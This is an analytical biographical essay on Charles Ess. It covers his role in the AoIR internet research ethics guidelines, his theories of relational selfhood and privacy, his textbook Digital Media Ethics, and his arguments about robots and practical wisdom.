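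### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

The committee had written its guidelines for an internet of newsgroups, email lists and chat rooms. Within a few years, people were sharing their photographs, friendships and daily movements on sites such as MySpace and Facebook. Ess served a term as AoIR's president in the late 2000s, during this change. Smartphones then spread, and from about 2010 researchers increasingly worked with "big data", collections too large for anyone to read message by message.

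Annette Markham and Elizabeth Buchanan led the second version, which appeared in 2012, and Ess contributed to it. They kept the questions but paid more attention to how researchers work and to the ethical choices that arise throughout a project. They also asked when a data set is still, in effect, a person. In 2008, for example, a group of researchers released the Facebook profiles of students at an unnamed American college, with the names removed. The information scholar Michael Zimmer described how people soon worked out that the college was Harvard. The researchers had never spoken to most of these students, so an ethics board looking for "subjects" in the old sense could easily have missed them.

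Ess thought the old version remained useful alongside the new one. In his foreword to Zimmer and Kinder-Kurlanda's *Internet Research Ethics for the Social Age* (2017), he recalled having argued that the 2002 advice on informed consent could still be useful in big-data projects. He also saw a third phase beginning. More researchers were treating people as formed by their relationships, so that a study of one person's messages also concerned that person's friends and family. Others worried about depending on data from companies and governments whose interests could conflict with honest research.

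Work on version 3.0 began at AoIR's 2016 conference in Berlin, where, for the first time, most of the speakers and participants in the ethics panels came from outside the United States. In a call for volunteers, AoIR gave this as a main reason for a new version, along with technical developments that the earlier versions covered only partly or not at all. Ess, Zimmer and Anja Bechmann of Aarhus University were co-chairs, and aline shakti franzke, who writes her name without capitals, later joined them. Members were to work unpaid for 20 to 30 hours a year for about three years. The first 28 members included a research manager at Facebook and a researcher at Microsoft, but still nobody based in Africa or Latin America. In the call, AoIR asked scholars from those regions and from Asia to volunteer.

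The result has two dates. AoIR (2019) announced it on 5 December 2019, but the recommended citation gives 2020. It supplements the earlier versions without replacing them, as franzke, Ess and colleagues, in *IRE 3.0 guidelines now available*, told AoIR's members. At the association's 2019 conference in Brisbane, Ess contrasted all three versions:

| Version | Led by | Emphasis, according to Ess |
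|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2002) | Ess | A largely pragmatic approach |
| 2.0 (2012) | Markham and Buchanan | Research practices and their contexts |
| 3.0 (2019/2020) | franzke, Bechmann, Zimmer and Ess | The whole course of a project, and the protection of researchers |

Considering the whole course of a project helps researchers handle consent. They can't ask a million users for permission before collecting their posts, but they can ask the dozen they want to quote before publishing. Concern for researchers themselves was newer. Research ethicists had generally assumed that the scholar was the powerful party, but researchers who study extremists or online harassment may receive threats or spend months looking at violent images. DATALAB, Bechmann's research centre at Aarhus, said the new version was needed partly because distrust of the internet had grown after large data thefts and the Cambridge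 Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

### Use, criticism and present standing

As early as 2002, one subscriber to AoIR's mailing list hoped the guidelines would help persuade her university that studying the internet was respectable. Ethics advisers later used them too. Erden's *Social media research*, guidance for the University of Twente in the Netherlands, lists version 3.0 among the documents consulted, alongside those of the British Psychological Society and Norway's national research ethics committee. In Turkey, M. Burak Özdemir translated the same version as *İnternet Araştırmaları* (2020). These examples show that people outside AoIR read the guidelines, but not how often an ethics board changed its decision because of them.

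The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites all three versions and credits the 2002 document as one source of the field's accepted definition. The entry is not a fully independent source, since Buchanan and Zimmer originally wrote it. It also reports that the American agencies that share the main federal rules on human subjects have never issued formal guidance on internet research, which helps explain the demand for such guidelines.

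One objection to a list of questions is that it leaves researchers unprotected. A doctoral student can answer all of them conscientiously and still have no rule to point to if a board rejects her project or a forum's members feel betrayed. The committee's original task already implied AoIR's reply, because a rule strict enough to protect her would have suited only some kinds of research and given bad advice about the rest. Her written answers also give her reasons to present to the board, which are a good defence if its members are willing to listen. A nervous board may simply refuse, and a chapter on Canadian boards in Zimmer and Kinder-Kurlanda's book is titled "We Tend to Err on the Side of Caution".

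In 2012, the computer security researchers Katherine Carpenter and David Dittrich proposed a larger change, in which review boards would focus less on consent and more on harm, since researchers can now hurt people without dealing with them. They suggested replacing "human subjects research" with "human harming research". AoIR's questions about vulnerability already reflect some of this concern with harm, though consent remains central to them.

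Version 3.0 was still the latest in June 2026, when AoIR's *Ethics* page listed Zimmer, Bechmann and Ylva Hård af Segerstad of the University of Gothenburg as the committee's chairs. Ess was no longer among them. The guidelines cover research with artificial intelligence, but they date from three years before ChatGPT made training AI systems on online text at large scale a matter of public argument. According to the Stanford entry, that argument and the limits platforms now put on access to their data have brought new attention to internet research ethics. The entry counts collecting training data as a possible form of internet research.

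The questions from 2002 still apply to such data. People who posted on a support forum in 2005 may have known that strangers could read their messages, but they could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on them, and it is now too late to ask most of these people beforehand. American regulators were supposed to re-examine what counts as "identifiable private information" within a year of revising their rules and at least every four years after that, but the entry reports that they have not yet done so. AoIR can advise companies that do research outside the existing regulations but has no power over them, and the entry leaves open what protects people in those cases.

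## Aarhus and Oslo: media ethics, editing and social robots

In 2009 Ess became a professor at Aarhus University's Department of Information and Media Studies. A November 2012 biography from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health gives his title as "Professor MSO", a Danish professorship with special responsibilities. It also lists undated guest professorships at the IT University in Copenhagen, at Trier in Germany, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim and in Nîmes. By November 2012 he had left Aarhus for the University of Oslo, where he was associate professor in media studies.

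He later became a full professor in Oslo and then emeritus. His published biographies don't give dates for either step, but two Swedish reviewers called him professor emeritus in 2021. He kept publishing in retirement. The latest item on his University of Oslo profile is a 2023 introduction, written with Elisabetta Locatelli and aline shakti franzke, to a set of papers on two decades of internet research ethics.

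At the CATaC conferences, Ess had mainly asked how culture shapes people's use of technology. In Aarhus and Oslo he paid more attention to how technology changes the people who use it.

### From the printed page to the network

Ess distinguishes two conceptions of the self. One is a self-contained individual who reflects alone, chooses her own goals and enters relationships because they suit her. He finds this conception in John Locke and Kant. The other is the relational self, a person constituted by relationships, who is first of all somebody's daughter, neighbour or colleague. He finds it in Aristotle, Confucian thought and recent feminist ethics. Ess treats the two as ends of a scale, since nobody is purely one or the other.

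Ess (2010), in *Brave New Worlds*, connected this scale with the history of media. He relied on Harold Innis, Marshall McLuhan and Walter Ong, who explained large social changes by the dominant means of communication. On this theory, long practice in reading and writing taught people to see themselves as separate and critical individuals, and print prepared the way for modern science and democracy. A person writing a diary, for example, has to order her thoughts alone, and she can reread and revise them. Electronic media then brought back some features of speech, which is quick, sociable and soon gone. Ong, who called this "secondary orality", expected people to add the new skills to those of reading and writing, but Ess feared that people who grew up online would lose the older skills.

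He called the new kind of person the "smeared-out self", by loose analogy with quantum physics. A particle has many possible locations until somebody measures it. Someone with hundreds of Facebook contacts is likewise spread over hundreds of possible conversations and takes them up one at a time.

The historical half of this argument is very hard to test. Ess wrote of strong correlations between print and democracy, but trade, cities and religion changed in the same centuries. For the half about the present, he relied on the linguist Naomi Baron, who thought that people immersed in "fast text" such as tweets might lose the ability to follow a long argument. But tweets are writing, so they are an odd example of a return to speech.

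His comparison of East and West raises a bigger problem. He reported that young people in China, Japan and Thailand were demanding individual privacy, which baffled their elders, while young Westerners were moving away from it. Until 1985, the only Chinese word for privacy had meant something shameful or hidden. If networks make people more relational, they should have done so in China too. Ess attributed the Asian change partly to Western cultural models, which is plausible. But if culture can outweigh the medium in Asia, it may also explain much of the change in the West, and he offers no way to separate the two.

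### Privacy and consent

A person with a relational sense of self wants to protect more than facts about herself. In *New selves, new research ethics* (2015), Ess used the theory of "contextual integrity" developed by Helen Nissenbaum, who had served on his AoIR committee. The theory defines privacy as a flow of information that fits the setting in which people shared it. For example, patients accept that a doctor may show their test results to a specialist, but they would object if the doctor sold the same results to a marketing company.

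Ess's best evidence comes from small studies of how people behave online. Patricia Lange described YouTube users who labelled their videos so that only friends and relatives could find them, and others who told near-strangers their sexual orientation but not their home address. Stine Lomborg studied a Danish blogger and her readers, who talked about personal matters but quickly changed the subject when somebody went too far. These people drew a boundary around a group, which counts against the common complaint that internet users no longer care about privacy.

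They had not necessarily become a different kind of self. Someone who shows photographs to her friends and hides them from her employer may simply be an individual controlling her information. Ess himself has described the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but accept a free service's terms without reading them. Convenience could explain much of what he attributes to changing selves.

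The argument has a clearer use in research ethics. A participant who lets a researcher read their messages cannot consent for the people who sent them. Norway's national guidelines, which Ess recommended as a model, already require researchers to respect participants' close relationships as well as their privacy.

He also examined three projects designed to record what people did on their smartphones. Device Analyzer, at the University of Cambridge, had attracted over 17,000 volunteers. Its app estimated each phone's location every five minutes and logged calls, but it replaced phone numbers with codes and did not collect the content of messages. A Danish project, sponsored by the telephone company Telenor, worked in a similar way under a four-page legal agreement. The third, somewhere in Scandinavia, would have recorded texts, browsing and photographs, but its researchers abandoned it after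 receiving outdated and inconsistent advice from their university and the national authorities.

Ess concluded that research ethics needs guidelines better suited to relational selves. The cases only partly support this conclusion. His account of the failed project came from one anonymous researcher, and contradictory rules would have stopped it regardless of what its participants thought about selfhood. In the other two cases, measures designed to protect individuals also protected their friends.

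A later study illustrates his point better. Ylva Hård af Segerstad, who lost her young daughter, has researched a closed Facebook group for bereaved parents to which she belongs. Ess (2021) recounts in *Guest editorial* that she decided not to collect the group's posts automatically, partly because what parents tell each other there belongs to more than one person. Anonymity was also difficult because some parents want the public to hear their story. A consent form signed at the start of a project cannot settle such questions, because the answers depend on relationships that continue throughout the project.

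### What might happen to democracy

Ess thinks that virtue ethics suits relational selves especially well. Utilitarians and Kantians usually imagine one person who decides alone and bears full responsibility, while Aristotle and Confucius were more concerned with the qualities people need in order to live together. Harm online may result from small acts by thousands of people, and for such cases Ess also sees promise in the philosopher Luciano Floridi's "distributed morality", which spreads responsibility across a network.

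But the societies that understood people through their relationships were mostly hierarchies, in which sons obeyed fathers and subjects obeyed rulers. Ess worries that if people lose the habit of independent reflection, they may lose the kind of self that liberal democracy depends on. In 2010 he borrowed the media critic Neil Postman's contrast between George Orwell, who imagined a government that controls people by inflicting pain, and Aldous Huxley, who in *Brave New World* imagined people controlled through pleasure who come to love their oppression. Ess thought the internet was closer to Huxley's vision, and warned of "falling in love with the technologies of our enslavement". In a talk two years later he extended the worry to equality between men and women.

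He admitted that this might sound alarmist. His prediction needs evidence, for example that heavy internet users are more willing to accept authority or less committed to equality, but he did not show this in 2010. As a remedy, he turned to "relational autonomy", feminist philosophers' term for the view that people become capable of making their own choices through their relationships with others. A child may learn to think for herself because her parents let her argue with them. Ess hopes that this idea can preserve the right to disobey while giving up the picture of the solitary individual. It shows that people can be shaped by their relationships and still disobey, but not that networked media will produce such people.

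### *Digital Media Ethics* and its reviewers

Ess wrote his textbook for readers who are neither philosophers nor technology professionals. He assumes, with Aristotle, that they already have some practical wisdom from ordinary life. Each chapter presents cases, and readers then use a "toolkit" of ethical theories to work through questions for discussion and writing. This confidence in ordinary users has some historical support. Ess pointed out in his 2017 encyclopedia article that members of Usenet discussion groups worked out "netiquette", rules of courtesy for online discussion, with little or no help from ethicists.

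The first edition (2009) had 200 pages. Ess dates the second to 2012 in one place and 2013 in another. The third (2020) has 343 pages. Ess (2020) wrote in its preface that optimism about the internet seemed to have peaked around 2012. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and China's social credit system had since given people reasons for pessimism. He revised every chapter and dropped dozens of references, but the reference list still grew by about 30 percent. New topics included death online, sex robots and the Fairphone, a smartphone he used as a case study in ethical design.

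He also gave virtue ethics a larger place, and wrote that it had become central to the European Union's work on standards for artificial intelligence. This was an overstatement, and a year later he acknowledged that important documents behind the EU's approach do not name virtue ethics, although they refer to flourishing and well-being.

The reviews were mostly favourable. Times Higher Education gave the first edition a lukewarm review, recommending it "as a stimulating introduction, sometimes". The media scholar Grant Bollmer (2014), in *Big Data, Small Media*, admired the second edition because Ess avoids easy answers and doesn't tell readers what to think. He added that the book would probably frustrate readers who want clear judgments. That is a drawback in a textbook, but Ess accepted it deliberately, as he had when he helped write research guidelines as questions.

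Marco Tiozzo and Torbjörn Ott, the two Swedish reviewers, recommended the third edition as knowledgeable and engaging, but found it repetitive and sometimes dated, with a copyright chapter that still used CDs and file sharing as examples. Their main complaint was about ethical pluralism. They too doubted that cultures using the same word share a norm, and they added that applying one norm in different ways does not make Ess a pluralist, since even a utilitarian could support the death penalty where it deters murder and oppose it where it doesn't. They thought Ess should have left out this part of the theory and kept to practical questions.

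Their proposed cut would have made the textbook clearer but less distinctive, because the comparison of cultures is what Ess adds to the standard theories. Like some CATaC participants, they also objected to his generalizations about cultures, such as his use of Confucianism to explain the values of more than a billion Chinese people.

### Editor and collaborator

Ess introduced the first issue of *The Journal of Media Innovations* in 2014 and, as its editor, wrote introductions to later issues, including one on innovation in newsrooms. He also contributed a commentary and a chapter to *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015), which Floridi edited. The book came out of the Onlife Initiative, a European Commission project in which scholars reconsidered what it means to be human when people can no longer separate life online from life offline. Ess had made a similar claim in 2010, writing that the distinction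 between "real" and "virtual" no longer meant much in developed countries. In a later article, he and the philosopher Judith Simon called the initiative "a concept reengineering exercise".

His last large editorial project brought together two groups of scholars he had belonged to for years. Early in 2019 Simon Rogerson, chief editor of the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, proposed publishing papers from AoIR's conferences. In *Viewpoint*, Ess (2020) introduced the plan to the journal's readers, many of them specialists in computer ethics. Work on version 3.0 of the AoIR guidelines delayed the project by a year. He and franzke then organised two panels at the 2020 conference, and the first joint issue appeared in September 2021 with six papers.

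Two of the six criticised virtue ethics, the approach Ess himself favours. Bastiaan Vanacker cited experiments in moral psychology that cast doubt on stable character traits and suggest that how people act often depends on details of the situation. He added that virtue ethicists tell us to imitate good people, but with a new technology it may be unclear whom to imitate. Morten Bay, who wrote about Confucian virtue ethics, objected that corporations and government agencies make most of the important choices about technology, and that individuals' self-cultivation does not make an organisation behave well. He also argued that Confucian ethics discourages people from defying their superiors, so a Confucian would have trouble approving of the Google employees who forced the company to end its AI work for the US military.

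Ess agreed with Bay about disobedience, which he considers essential to democracy. He answered the charge that virtue ethics is too individualistic by saying that people have always learned virtues in a community. That is true, but it doesn't address companies, which make decisions yet have no character to cultivate. Ess could answer that companies consist of people who do have one, as the Google protest showed, but then he would need to explain how their virtues can prevail over the company's incentives.

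### Can a robot have practical wisdom?

Ess does not oppose social robots, machines designed to interact with people. He has written favourably about Paro, a robotic baby seal used in dementia care, and KASPAR, a robot for autistic children. He also researched job interviews with Sladjana Nørskov, the philosopher Johanna Seibt and others. For a 2020 paper, they used short video scenes in an experimental survey of how fair applicants consider an interview conducted through a robot. A 2022 paper included employers and used a remotely operated robot as a "fair proxy", a stand-in that can hide a person's age or skin colour. People judging a filmed scene have no job at stake, so their answers may differ from those of real applicants.

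He doubts that robots can make moral judgments. At a 2016 conference in Aarhus he gave a paper on whether they can, *Phronēsis for Machine Ethics*. In an abstract from the same period, *Phronēsis, Love, and "Complete Sex"*, he wrote that *phronesis*, consciousness and genuine emotions "remain computationally intractable". "Remain" could mean that no machine could ever have them or only that nobody yet knows how to build one that does, though his reasons fit the first reading better.

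One reason is that *phronesis* begins where rules conflict or run out, while a computer follows rules. This argument confuses rules of conduct with the rules that govern how a person or machine works. Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that a person may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by laws of nature. Similarly, a machine that learned from thousands of judged cases might judge a new one without containing any rule about ethics, even though every step of its arithmetic followed a rule.

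Ess also points to self-correction, the skill he admires in Plato's ship's pilot. But an autopilot constantly corrects its course, so self-correction alone doesn't distinguish people from machines. The obvious further difference is that an autopilot keeps to a course somebody else has set, whereas a wise person can also judge that the destination is wrong. Judging the destination is harder, but that is no reason to think a machine could never do it.

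His appeal to feeling and embodiment is more persuasive. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any goal, good or bad. A wise person also wants the right things and feels the right way about them. If a machine feels and wants nothing, it cannot be wise in this sense, but that would not prove that its decisions were worse than a human's.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how *phronesis* is defined. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, presented at the same conference, the philosopher John Sullins described it as a skill that most people have and need practice to master. He argued that designers must solve the problem of artificial *phronesis* to bring robots into daily life. Groff and Symons (2023) set aside current technology and asked whether a machine could in principle make wise judgments as Aristotle understood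 them. Ess's argument is best read as an answer to their question, and it succeeds only if machines cannot have feelings and desires, which he mostly assumes rather than proves.

Ess has a related worry that does not depend on that assumption. He often repeats Norbert Wiener's warning against handing a machine the responsibility for choosing between good and evil. Even if an autonomous weapon chose its targets wisely, somebody would still have to answer for the deaths.

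The body is also central to "Body stakes", a 2022 paper on biometrics, the measurement of faces, fingerprints and other bodily features. In it, Ess, the media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist and four others proposed an "existential ethics of care" for living with biometrics and AI.

### Sex robots and "de-skilling"

Ess's best-known public comment on robots is a 2017 article in *The Guardian*. Its summary warned that sex robots could lead to "ethical and emotional de-skilling". The idea of moral deskilling comes from Shannon Vallor, as Ess acknowledges. Virtues depend on practice, so people may lose them when a machine takes away the chances to exercise them.

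He developed the argument between two extremes. In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), David Levy predicted that by the middle of the century robots would talk about anything and have human-like emotions. He thought a convincing imitation of love would be enough for people to fall in love with them. He expected great pleasure for everyone and less prostitution and loneliness. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson replied with a campaign to ban sex robots. She argued that Levy took prostitution as his model, in which the buyer may ignore what the other person feels, and that new sex technologies seemed to accompany more prostitution, not less.

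Ess took his middle position from the philosopher Sara Ruddick. In what she called "complete sex", two people respond to each other as persons and equals, and each wants the other to welcome their desire. A robot cannot take part because it has no desires. It also never refuses its owner, and Ess thinks a partner's freedom to say no teaches people patience, empathy and forgiveness. But Ruddick did not think all other sex was bad, and Ess accepts that robots might help people who cannot find a partner. He therefore doesn't support Richardson's ban.

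The argument about complete sex is convincing as long as robots have no desires of their own. The deskilling argument is a prediction about behaviour, and Ess cites no study showing that people who use such machines become less empathetic. He mentions a survey in which men were consistently more favourable than women to sex with robots, but it measured attitudes, not the effects of using them. People also practise patience with their children, friends and colleagues, and may not need a sexual partner to keep the skill.

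Ess himself suspects that most people would soon find sex with a robot boring, which weakens the prediction. If he is right, most of them will go back to human partners before they have lost much. The danger would then be greatest for people who don't have that choice, the same people he thinks the robots might help.
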